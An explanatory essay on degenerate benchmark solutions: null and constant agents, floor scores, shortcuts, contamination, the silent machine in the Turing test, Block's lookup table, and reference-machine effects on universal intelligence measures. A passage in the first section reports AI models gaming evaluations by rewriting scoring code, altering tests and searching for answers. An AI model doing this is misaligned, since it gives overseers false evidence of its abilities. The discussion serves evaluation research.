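# Degenerate solutions to intelligence and agent benchmarks, and what counts as an agent

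## How a benchmark turns behaviour into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule that turns a system's behaviour into a score. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems, and companies quote the results when they release a new model. Some benchmarks, however, give high scores to systems that plainly lack the ability being tested. A program that does nothing can pass part of a customer service test, and a program that gives the same answer to every question can satisfy a poorly designed grader. Such solutions are called "degenerate", a term from mathematics for a solution that meets the stated conditions in a trivial way.

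Definitions of an agent can fail in the same way as tests. An agent is roughly something that acts and does not merely have things happen to it. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed conditions for being one, but some of those conditions hold for objects that hardly anyone would call agents.

### The parts of an evaluation

In a hypothetical test of an airline's service desk, each task consists of a written request and a criterion for success. For example, a customer wants to move her flight to Friday, her ticket permits the change, and the task counts as done if her booking shows Friday at the end. The task also comes with an environment, in this case a copy of the airline's booking database and tools for reading and changing it. The evaluator sets the database to a known starting state and gives the request to the system being tested.

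That system usually has two parts: a language model, which only takes in text and produces text, and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The scaffold sends the model the request, carries out any command in the reply (look up the booking, change the date), adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model's reply marks the task as finished or the budget runs out. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines an agent as a pair of model and scaffold.

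The transcript is the full record of what the system saw, wrote and did in one run. The scorer takes the transcript, along with the final state of the environment if the task calls for it, and returns a pass, a fail or a partial mark. The transcript and the final state can disagree. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends its transcript by saying it has booked a flight, where success depends on whether the database holds a reservation. The scorer can be code, a test suite, a person or a second language model, called a judge model.

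Small faults in these parts can change the final score substantially. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the scorer rejected 96.12 when the reference answer was 96.124991…, that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. With those bugs fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. Because both changes were made together, we can't tell from these scores how much each contributed.

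The last step is to combine the marks on single tasks into an aggregate score. Outputs vary from run to run, so evaluators often run each task several times and then have to choose how to count the results. Under pass@k, an agent passes a task if it succeeds at least once in k tries, while under pass^k it must succeed every time. An agent that succeeds three times in four has about a 98% chance of passing under pass@3 and about a 42% chance under pass^3. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide by a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns evaluators that the choice among such rules affects what they are measuring.

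### Policies that ignore the task

A policy is the rule a system uses to pick its next output from what it has observed so far. A degenerate policy scores well on a test without having the capacity the test's makers wanted to measure.

Suppose the airline test has ten tasks. In six, the customer asks for something the rules permit, and two of those six customers want to cancel. In the other four, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The scorer compares the final database with the correct one. For the four forbidden requests, the database should be unchanged.

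| System | Permitted requests passed (of 6) | Forbidden requests passed (of 4) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 4 | 40% |
| Cancels every customer's booking | 2 | 0 | 20% |
| Tries to help, never refuses | 3 | 0 | 30% |
| Mostly competent | 5 | 3 | 80% |

The system in the top row is a null agent, a degenerate policy that takes no action or returns empty output. The one below it is a constant policy, which gives the same output for every input. A null agent is also a constant policy, since its output is always empty. The third system can find and change bookings, which the null agent can't do, but it scores ten points lower than the null agent.

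The four forbidden requests belong in the test. Anthropic advises evaluators to test both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it shouldn't, because a test made only of permitted requests would reward a system that says yes to everyone. The fault is that the scorer checks only the database, which looks the same whether the system considered a request and refused it or simply did nothing.

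Requiring an agent to pass each task several times in a row makes the problem worse. An agent with a 75% chance of passing each task on any given attempt scores 75% on single attempts, 42% if it must pass three times in a row, and 32% if it must pass four times. The null agent, which does nothing, always behaves the same way, so it scores 40% under all three rules and comes out ahead when agents must pass four times.

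The floor score is the score that the best input-ignoring policy gets on a benchmark. With *n* tasks, let *s<sub>i</sub>(a)* be 1 if the fixed output *a* passes task *i* and 0 if it fails. A constant policy then scores

*S(a)* = (*s*<sub>1</sub>*(a)* + … + *s<sub>n</sub>(a)*) / *n*,

and the floor is the largest value of *S(a)* over all possible outputs *a*, where an output may be a whole fixed sequence of actions. In the airline test it is 40%. A policy that picks its outputs at random, without reading the task, scores on average a weighted mean of the values *S(a)*, and a mean cannot exceed the largest value it averages. So a random agent gives a lower estimate of the floor, and the true floor may lie higher.

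In practice, evaluators mostly report the null agent and the random agent, because searching every fixed sequence of actions is infeasible. Their scores can differ considerably. *AutoPILOT* (2026), which tests agents on real-time video games, ran both. The null agent won no tasks, while an agent that sent random valid moves won 5.8% of them, and 10.0% in the games with hostile surroundings. Running only the null agent would have put the floor at zero. *CogArena* (2026), a set of psychology experiments for AI agents, ran a script that presses random valid keys for ten sessions on each task, and scored it with the same code as the real agents. The makers tightened, replaced or dropped checks in an early version that random key-presses passed too easily. The script still averaged 0.184 on the part of the score based on statistical tests of direction, because a few such tests come out significant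 by chance.

### Four ways in which a score misleads

A high floor can make a score misleading. For example, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returns nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents.

A shortcut in the data is a different fault, because a system that uses it reads at least some of its input. The items contain a clue that goes with the right answer but has little to do with the ability under test. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) measured this by showing a model only the answer choices. On MMMU Pro, a test of questions about images with ten choices each, the model scored 51%, compared with 10% for blind guessing. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text,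 a model trained on the choices alone scored 87%. The same method reached 93% on GoldenSwag, which had looked better when researchers prompted models with the choices but didn't train them.

Models that answer correctly without seeing the question are not necessarily cheating. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes an item with the choices styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the can for the bad reason that it is the only drink. Or it might notice that the other three do not degrade, infer that the hidden question is about recycling, and answer that question properly. To tell these cases apart, the toolkit has models guess the missing question, and a judge model compares the guess with the original. The 51% and the 87% therefore limit what a score can prove about whether a model read the question, but they do not show that the models reasoned badly.

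Contamination means that the system saw the test's items or answers during training, so it may recall what it would otherwise have had to work out. The usual defence is to keep the questions or answers private. The American standards agency NIST began a programme in July 2026 to test AI models on data that developers cannot reach, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Hamin and Edelman, of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, use "solution contamination" for cases where an agent finds the answer during the test, on the internet or in a newer version of the code. Here, "contamination" alone means exposure in training.

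Finally, a system can interfere with the scorer, for instance by rewriting the code that reports whether its work passed. This is a form of reward hacking, which *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as maximizing a score without performing the intended task.

These faults require different levels of ability from the system. A null agent needs none, since submitting an empty file is enough. A model can exploit a shortcut in the data if it can pick up statistical regularities, even if it is weak at the task itself. Contamination helps any system that has been exposed to the test items and can store them, so a plain table of questions and answers would benefit as much as a large model. Only interference requires real capability, at least when the system must work out for itself how the scoring happens, find a weak point and act on it. Once somebody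 has found the weak point, a short script with no model in it can exploit it just as well.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied what happens when training heavily optimises a model against an imperfect measure of quality. It set aside interference, in which the model manipulates the measure, on the grounds that the models of the day were not powerful enough, but added that this could well change. By late 2025, NIST had cited several evaluators who caught models altering tests or searching for answers, and one experiment with deliberately impossible tasks in which the more capable models generally cheated more often. Interference therefore matters more as models improve, while the null agent's 40% becomes less important because good systems score far above it.

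### What a score is evidence of

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once central banks relied on them for control. Marilyn Strathern generalised this observation, known as Goodhart's law, in 1997 to say that a measure stops measuring well when people make it their target, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts.

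*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies Goodhart's law to benchmarks. Developers train on public data that includes the test items, report results selectively, or tune a model to its raters' preferences, and the score comes to measure that effort. This explanation fits contamination and interference with the scorer well. It fits the null agent less well, because nobody trained or tuned that program to do nothing, and it could already score 40% on the airline test the day the test came out. The closest match is extremal Goodhart, a mechanism listed in *Embedded Agency* (2019), in which a correlation holds over the usual range of cases but fails outside it. When a system is trying to serve customers, an unchanged database after a forbidden request is decent evidence that the system knows the rules. The null agent is outside that range because it leaves the database unchanged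 whatever the request.

Construct validity is the wider notion of whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. In the social sciences, a construct is a quantity that no one can measure directly, such as mathematical reasoning or intelligence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks the step from construct to published result into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems in a few words or figures, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The claim is whatever the makers conclude about reasoning from the matches. For the paper, 29 reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined their phenomenon, though nearly half of those definitions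 were contested, and only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces one classical check to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Scores on different tests of the same construct should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and those correlations should also distinguish the construct from others (discriminant validity). The check is useful, but tests that share a flaw can still pass the convergent part. If the wording of the choices gives away the answers in five multiple-choice tests, their scores may agree for that reason.

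Zhu and colleagues set two requirements for tests of agents. Task validity requires that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the target capability. Outcome validity requires that the scorer reports success if and only if the agent has completed the task. A faulty software repair that passes an incomplete set of tests violates outcome validity. The null agent on the airline test violates task validity because, by the test's own criterion, it completes four requests without any ability to handle tickets.

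NIST holds that a result is invalid when the solution goes against the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood or intended. This is the only workable rule for a null agent, which has no intentions to examine. But passing an agent benchmark doesn't make a program an agent under every definition. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines an AI agent as a system that works autonomously towards goals, uses tools, and decides for itself, step by step, how to complete a task. The null agent has no goals, uses no tools and decides nothing. Under a thinner definition, which requires only a model and a scaffold, a model that always returned an empty reply would still qualify. If a program that does nothing can pass a test for agents, either the test or the idea of an agent needs repair.

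## Silence and lookup tables in the Turing test

The Turing test also has a trivial solution, because a machine that never replies can pass under one way of scoring it. This result depends on a pass mark of 30%, which Alan Turing did not set in the paper that introduced the test.

### Turing's game and the 30% mark

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game for three people. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman, who are out of sight and known only as X and Y, and then has to say which is which. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He proposes this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?" Most later versions leave out the man and the woman and ask a judge to tell a machine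 from a human.

Turing's question compares how often a machine and a man fool the interrogator, so it has no fixed pass mark. If men fooled the interrogator in 40% of games, a machine would have to do so in about 40% too. The famous 70% figure comes from a forecast eight pages later. Turing believed that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

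Warwick and Shah (2016), in *Taking the fifth amendment in Turing's imitation game*, turn this forecast into a rule. Because the forecast has interrogators being right at most 70% of the time, a machine passes if judges fail to identify it correctly in at least 30% of its five-minute conversations. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, object that the figure belongs to a separate prediction and not to the criterion. Turing's text supports them, since he presents the forecast as his own belief. The 30% threshold is also lenient, because judges who tossed a coin would be wrong half the time, while a machine can pass even if judges identify it correctly in most games.

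### Machines that did not reply

Warwick and Shah ran a series of Turing tests at the Royal Society in London on 7 June 2014. Each judge held two typed conversations side by side for five minutes, knowing that one partner was human and the other a machine. Judges could nevertheless mark each partner as human, machine or unsure on the score sheet.

The "unsure" mark makes silence a workable strategy. A judge who gets no reply has no evidence and will probably mark the partner "unsure". Warwick and Shah treat any judgment other than a correct identification as wrong, so an "unsure" counts in the machine's favor, and three wrong judgments in ten are enough to pass. A silent machine is a null agent that needs hardly any programming, and Warwick and Shah note that one could even remove the computer.

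The evidence comes from transcripts of real tests. At the Royal Society, one judge sent six messages to the chatbot Cleverbot, including "silence is golden" and "shhh", and got six blank replies. The judge marked Cleverbot "unsure" after correctly identifying the other partner as human. In an earlier series at the University of Reading in October 2008, the machine Brother Jerome received four "unsure" verdicts in 12 tests. That put it at 33%, just over the threshold, and one fewer would have left it below, at 25%.

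Warwick and Shah print three of Brother Jerome's four conversations, and the machine is completely silent in only one. In that one, a teenage judge asked about Mozart, then asked whether the partner was having computer trouble, and got no reply to either question. In another, the machine sent two odd remarks several minutes apart. The judge, a Microsoft consultant who made more correct classifications than anyone else in the series, noted that the test had failed for technical reasons. The third judge received a full stop, a "Tell me more..." and several blanks, and complained of not getting enough information. The printed evidence for a wholly silent machine is therefore two conversations, one with Cleverbot and one with Brother Jerome.

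Technical problems, not a strategy, kept both machines from responding, and both were the weakest conversationalists at their events. Warwick and Shah think it would be churlish to say that Brother Jerome passed the Turing test, but they hold that applying the rule rigorously leads to that result. They conclude that the test has a serious flaw, not that the machine was thinking, since by that standard stones would think too.

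### Whether silence should count as a pass

The Cleverbot judge had enough information to identify the machine, because only one of the two partners was human and the judge had already decided which one. In a test with two hidden partners, silence should therefore work only if the judge is also unsure about the human.

Warwick and Shah accept the logic but doubt that judges follow it. In their experience, judges often rate a machine on its own conversation and ignore what the other partner's identity implies. They add that judges frequently mistake hidden humans for machines, and a judge who did so would infer that the silent machine was the human. The Cleverbot verdict supports the first claim, but it also shows that the score sheet let a judge give two inconsistent marks. Turing's interrogator could answer only "X is A and Y is B" or the reverse, so under those rules the same judge would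 have had to name Cleverbot as the machine.

Turing's description of the game also leaves little room for silence. He writes that the man "must answer" when the interrogator asks him a question. He considered that a machine's best strategy might be something other than imitating a person, but thought this unlikely to matter much and assumed the machine would try to give the answers a person would naturally give. Warwick and Shah themselves quote another of his descriptions, in which the machine has to answer questions and a considerable portion of a jury "must be taken in by the pretence", so an unsure judge would not count toward that portion.

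They also acknowledge that the machine must give "satisfactory" and "sustained" answers, and then ask what happens if it declines to. The two words come from Turing's reply to an objection about consciousness, where he imagines an oral examination in which a machine defends its own sonnet line by line. He uses them to describe answers good enough to impress a sceptic. The words show the kind of performance he had in mind, but they are not a formal rule of the game.

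The evaluator must also choose how to score "unsure". Brother Jerome's four "unsure" verdicts add 33 percentage points to its score if each counts as a full win, 17 if each counts as half, and nothing if a machine wins only when a judge calls it human. Warwick and Shah have found no case in which a judge called a silent machine human. If no judge did, a silent machine would score zero under the last rule.

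A simpler repair would be to void any conversation in which a partner stays silent for more than 15 or 20 seconds. Warwick and Shah reject this for several reasons. The limit would have to apply to the hidden humans too, and the organisers would have to tell them to reply quickly, which would make them more mechanical and so easier to imitate. The software would need to track key presses, or it would cut off a person typing a long sentence. A machine could get round the limit by typing letters and deleting them, or by sending a full stop as Brother Jerome did. Turing set no time limit for replies, and Warwick and Shah consider it unscientific to throw out results because one dislikes them.

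The point about slow humans is good, because in one of Turing's own sample exchanges the player takes about 30 seconds to add two numbers, and a 20-second limit would have voided the conversation. The charge of throwing out unwelcome results is weaker, because organisers could fix a rule for broken connections before the test begins. The test needs no time limit if the judge has to choose which of two partners is the human.

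### Block's lookup-table machine

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) raises an objection that those repairs don't address. Block set aside careless judges and bad scoring and considered the strongest form of the idea behind the test, that intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is the capacity to give a sensible reply to any sequence of remarks. He then described a machine that has this capacity but, in his view, no intelligence.

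A person can type only so many characters in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every such conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might answer as a particular person would, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with A, picks one at random and sends its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and sends the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way until the hour is up.

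Block says this lookup-table machine has the intelligence of a toaster. Unlike a null agent, it responds to everything the interrogator types, and trick questions don't expose it. When Block was a judge in the 2005 Loebner Prize, a Turing-test contest, he typed non-words such as "cslkjslw" at the hidden partners, according to Warwick and Shah. A complete table would include a sensible response to those as well. Turing had considered a much smaller device, a recording of someone reading a sonnet with a switch to play it. He suggested that sustained questioning would distinguish it from a machine that could discuss the poem, but Block's table would pass that questioning too.

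The obvious reply is that nobody could build it. Take an alphabet of 30 symbols (the letters, a space and a few punctuation marks) and a short conversation of 1,000 characters. The number of possible strings is

30<sup>1000</sup> = 10<sup>1000 × log<sub>10</sub> 30</sup> ≈ 10<sup>1477</sup>,

while the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Most of these strings are nonsense, but Block gets a similar figure by counting sensible sentences. He supposes that there are 10<sup>15</sup> sensible sentences of 20 words and that an hour's test takes about a hundred of them, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations.

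Block also describes a smaller version, a branching tree that stores one reply to each thing the interrogator might type. The number of branches then depends only on the interrogator's half of the conversation. If that half is 500 characters long, the tree needs about 30<sup>500</sup>, or 10<sup>739</sup>, branches, which is also too many to build.

Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible. If someone defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, a single conceivable case of that capacity without intelligence refutes the definition, even if the case is physically impossible. This seems right as an objection to a definition, but it weakens the test much less as a source of evidence. No real machine can store every hour-long conversation, so one that replies sensibly for an hour to questions its makers did not foresee must be doing something other than retrieving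 whole conversations.

A defender of the test might also say that it did detect intelligence, namely that of the people who wrote the table. Block agrees, but objects that the test can't tell a machine's own intelligence from its builders'. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but his moves aren't evidence of his own ability. Block says that if a program's builders give it general ways to learn and solve problems, the intelligence it shows is its own. But when the table produces a pun, one of the programmers had already thought of that pun for that exact conversation. Block also holds that a table that came into being by cosmic accident, with no builders at all, would be just as unintelligent, because the machine would still only look things up.

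The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed amending the definition so that sensible replies count only if the machine produces them without an exponential explosion of search, in which each added step multiplies the work. Block objects that this concedes his main point, since the definition now depends on what happens inside the machine and not only on its replies. He also finds the amendment ambiguous. If the machine only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some variant of Block's table might qualify, but if it must avoid the explosion altogether, humans might not qualify, because nobody knows whether human thought avoids it. Block's other counterexample, a computer that imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body, is less persuasive than the table, and he admits that his argument for it is incomplete.

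For a practical test, a fixed limit on storage avoids the ambiguity. Turing's forecast happens to include one, because it was about computers that could store about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits. With 30 symbols there are 729 million possible openings of six characters. A table that stored only one binary digit for each would fill nearly three quarters of such a computer, and a table for seven characters would not fit. The limit would rule out Block's machine, but it would also confirm his claim that behaviour alone doesn't determine whether a machine is intelligent.

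### ELIZA as a baseline

Block thought that a more modest machine might do as well as most people, who get bored, misread questions and ramble. It would combine a small set of stored conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. ELIZA imitates a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If the user mentions their father, it may ask what else comes to mind about him. It changes "you" to "I" and "me" to "you" so that it can repeat a remark as a question. When it finds no key word, it returns to an earlier remark or sends a stock line. Block reports a version in about two hundred lines of BASIC, and says that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program in private.

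The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have used ELIZA as a comparison in a series of Turing tests. The first, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), was a public online game in which each judge met one partner at a time. ELIZA passed more often than GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022 that passed 20% of the time. They repeated the comparison under controlled conditions in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024).

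Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, then moved to the three-party form. Their 284 participants played 1,023 games. In each game, the judge spent five minutes talking to a human and a machine on a split screen, then said which was the human. Including ELIZA tested whether judges could detect a weak machine. If they had picked ELIZA as the human in half its games, a high score for a language model would have shown only that the judges were guessing.

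| Test | ELIZA | Best language model | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, one partner at a time | 22% | GPT-4, 49.7% | 66% |
| 2024, one partner at a time | 22% | GPT-4, 54% | 67% |
| 2025, two partners at once | 23% | GPT-4.5, 73% | 27% against GPT-4.5 |

The figures are the share of games in which judges took their partner for a human. In the two earlier tests, judges took about a third of the real people for machines, which supports Warwick and Shah's remark that this happens often. ELIZA's score barely changed across the three tests. It shows how well a few simple tricks can do, though it is not strictly a floor score, because ELIZA reads its input. The score is also only seven points below the 30% mark. One possible reason is that ELIZA's vague questions reveal little. Warwick and Shah observe that a single bad answer can undo ten good ones, which encourages developers to make their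 programs noncommittal.

GPT-4.5 had a 73% win rate when instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B had a 56% win rate with the same kind of prompt. Both scores fell sharply without it, according to *AI can seem more human than real humans*, UC San Diego's press release on the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. The scores therefore measure the model and its instructions together. A model that judges couldn't distinguish from a person would win about 50% of the time. At 73%, judges were detecting some difference between GPT-4.5 and the humans, but mistaking it for a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human.

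The 2025 judges had to choose, so none of this depends on how one scores an "unsure". The test included no silent machine, but its rules suggest that one could win only if a judge decided that a blank screen was the human and the person answering was the machine.

Other researchers have since varied the design. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a three-party test in Finnish. The test ran for two weeks in May 2026, and 66 people registered. Each participant was judge and respondent at once, and judges had to complete at least three questions before giving a final verdict. Machines still do worse in spoken conversation. Human judges in *Human or Machine?* (2026) correctly classified about 73% of recorded dialogues overall and 84% of those between a human and a machine. Nine AI models given the same task averaged 45%, and several labelled most dialogues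 as human regardless of the recording.

These tests mostly lack the comparison that Turing asked for, between a machine pretending to be someone and a human doing the same. Wellyanto and colleagues included a human impostor. They built a system that imitates one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that person's messages, and the author's friends and colleagues were the judges. When the system competed against friends who were also imitating the author, judges chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed against the real author, they chose the author in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance.

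## What trivial policies score on measures of general intelligence

A silent machine can exploit the Turing test only because a human judge has to interpret its silence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposed a measure that needs neither a judge nor a human to imitate. Its formula assigns a number to any system that acts, whether a chess program, a person or a null agent that outputs a blank on every turn. The null agent doesn't score zero, and one technical setting can be chosen so that it scores close to the maximum.

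### Legg and Hutter's formula

The formula makes precise the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It uses the framework of reinforcement learning, in which an agent and an environment take turns. On each turn the environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. The rewards define the goal, so a chess environment would pay for winning. The intelligence of a policy *π* is

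Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ* ∈ *E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup>.

*μ* is an environment, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup> is the policy's expected total reward in *μ*. The formula multiplies this reward by a weight, 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup>, and adds up the results for every environment in *E*.

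The weight depends on *K*(*μ*), the complexity of the environment. This is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment on a fixed general-purpose computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Their example is an intelligence test that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although a certain polynomial fits the same numbers and continues with 58.

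As a toy case, suppose that only three environments exist and that the agent can either press a button or output a blank. Gift gives a reward of 1 whatever the agent does. Button gives a reward of 1 if the agent presses on its first turn. Trap gives a total reward of 1, spread over several turns, if the agent outputs only blanks, but gives no further reward once the agent presses.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Blank policy earns | Policy that always presses earns |
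|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Button | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |
| Trap | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.281 | 0.375 |

The blank policy gets three quarters of the other policy's score, mostly from Gift. Legg and Hutter describe a similar environment, in which the reward is always maximal and even policies that "do nothing at all" are optimal. Gift adds the same amount to every policy's score, so it raises the blank policy's total without changing its rank. Trap does change the rank, because a policy earns more there by doing nothing.

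Legg and Hutter expect trivial policies to rank low over the full set of environments. They argue that an agent acting at random has the lowest intelligence of any agent that isn't trying to do badly, because it misses even the simplest regularities. A basic learner that records which actions have paid off, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher. It would also score higher than Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which plays one complex game very well but fails in almost every other environment. These rankings are plausible, but nobody can check them by calculating the scores, because no program can compute *K* for every environment.

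### Changing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) points out that a reference machine resembling Lisp, a programming language that is good at handling lists, would give more weight to environments that lists can describe compactly. Any general-purpose machine can simulate any other using a fixed translating program, or compiler, so switching machines changes an environment's complexity by no more than the length of a compiler. But the weights are powers of two, so a difference of 10 bits in complexity can multiply a weight by 1,024.

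In the toy case, if a second machine needs 5 bits for Button and 3 for Trap, the two weights swap, and so do the scores. The blank policy now gets 0.375 and the policy that always presses gets 0.281, although neither policy has changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that such a reversal is possible for any computable policy. For any margin, however small, there is a reference machine on which the policy scores within that margin of the maximum. They note that this holds even for a policy that does nothing.

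The proof builds an environment around the chosen policy, here the blank policy. As long as the agent outputs blanks, this environment behaves like a weighted mixture of all the ordinary environments. After the first output that isn't a blank, it gives no more reward, a state that Leike and Hutter call hell. They then construct a reference machine that gives this environment a weight of one half and the ordinary environments a combined weight of only *ε*/2. An agent that outputs anything else loses nearly all the reward it could have received, so outputting a blank is the best action unless the expected future reward from continuing to do so falls below *ε*. Leike and Hutter call this weighting a dogmatic prior because it makes the agent follow one arbitrary policy to avoid hell.

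A cruder version gives more extreme scores. Leike and Hutter put 99.9% of the weight on an environment in which one first action leads to full reward forever and the other to none. If the blank action earns the reward, the blank policy scores above 0.999, while any policy that starts with the other action scores below 0.001. The same method can give a strong agent a low score. AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable environment and maximises its expected reward, achieves the highest possible score on its own reference machine. On a machine that puts nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to no reward, it scores close to zero, while policies that start differently score close to 1.

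Leike and Hutter also describe a machine on which all policies get the same score if only rewards from a fixed number of turns count. Each program for this machine starts with a string of bits, one for each turn, which the machine uses to scramble the agent's actions before the environment receives them. All strings carry equal weight, so on average no action does better than any other. The blank policy therefore ties with every other policy for the highest score.

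Legg and Hutter write that their measure "does not depend on any subjective criteria". They also concede that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine, but they expect switching between simple machines to have little effect for highly intelligent agents. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter called the measure "entirely subjective". The proofs show that bad machines exist, but they don't show that a sensible person would pick one. Leike and Hutter regard these machines as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory test for naturalness. One attempt to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another found that no stable ranking exists.

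Another possible rule accepts a machine only if short compilers connect it, in both directions, with some ordinary machine. A limit on compiler length would exclude machines rigged to favour elaborate policies before it excluded one rigged to favour the blank policy. Apart from fixed costs, the compiler for a rigged machine has to describe only *ε* and the favoured policy, and "always output a blank" is about as short as a description can be. In the other direction, the compiler needs only 7 bits if *ε* is 1/128. The rule would also require someone to choose the ordinary machine first.

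The formula still gives a definite ranking once someone fixes the machine. But the ranking depends on the choice of machine, just as the results of an ordinary intelligence test depend on the choice of questions. Legg and Hutter had criticised such tests for reflecting their makers' culture and values.

### Balanced environments and a test that runs

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, wanted a test that could give a reliable result from a small sample of environments in limited time. They require environments to discriminate between agents, react immediately and be balanced. In a balanced environment, an agent that acts at random has an expected total reward of zero, so evaluators don't need to subtract a random agent's score afterwards.

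*An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011) describes an environment that meets the requirement. An agent sees a white ball and a black ball in two of three cells and can press the button for any one cell. The button for the white ball earns +1, the one for the black ball −1, and the one for the empty cell 0. A random agent presses each button equally often and averages zero, while an agent that learns to follow the white ball earns +1 every turn. Gift fails the requirement, as does any environment that sometimes gives positive rewards but never negative ones.

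A trivial policy can still score above zero in a balanced environment. If the white ball always stayed in the first cell, a policy that kept pressing the first button would earn +1 on every turn, although the random agent would still average zero. As in an ordinary benchmark, the random agent's score is the average of the constant policies' scores, so it doesn't show how well the best one does. Requiring balance also makes the measure less general, because Legg and Hutter wanted the set of environments to be as large as possible, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe leave out all those that don't meet their conditions.

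Legg and Veness turned the formula into software that measures what they call an agent's Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. The software generates random programs in BF, a language with eight symbols, to which they added a ninth that produces random values. Each program serves as an environment, and the agent's AIQ is its average reward over the sample. Random generation produces long programs less often than short ones, and this takes the place of the factor 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup>. The first bit of each program determines whether to reverse the sign of every reward, which gives a random agent an AIQ of zero.

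Most agents ran on 10,000 sampled environments. With 100,000 turns per environment, they ranked as expected. The random agent scored zero, an agent that only averaged the reward for each action scored higher, several standard learning algorithms scored higher still, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI, scored highest. But MC-AIXI learned slowly and did not rank first in shorter trials, so the ranking depends partly on how long the test runs.

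The approximation leaves out some of the environments that the formula covers. Legg and Veness discard any environment that needs more than 1,000 computing steps for a turn, which removes about one program in ten. They also discard programs that don't both read the agent's actions and write an output. This helps stop null agents from scoring well, since an environment like Gift doesn't need to read the agent's actions, but it also changes the set of environments being tested. They don't know an environment's true complexity, only the length of one program that produces it. They got similar results with several minor variations of their reference machine, but didn't try a fundamentally different one. They describe the similar results as a single data point in favour of their belief that a simple machine will rank agents sensibly.

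### Rewards with a mirror image

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, extend the idea of reversed rewards to the full formula. They allow rewards from −1 to 1 and pair each environment with a twin that differs only in the sign of every reward. They construct a reference machine on which each program starts with the word POS or NEG. Changing POS to NEG turns the program for an environment into an equally long program for its twin, so the two environments have the same complexity and weight.

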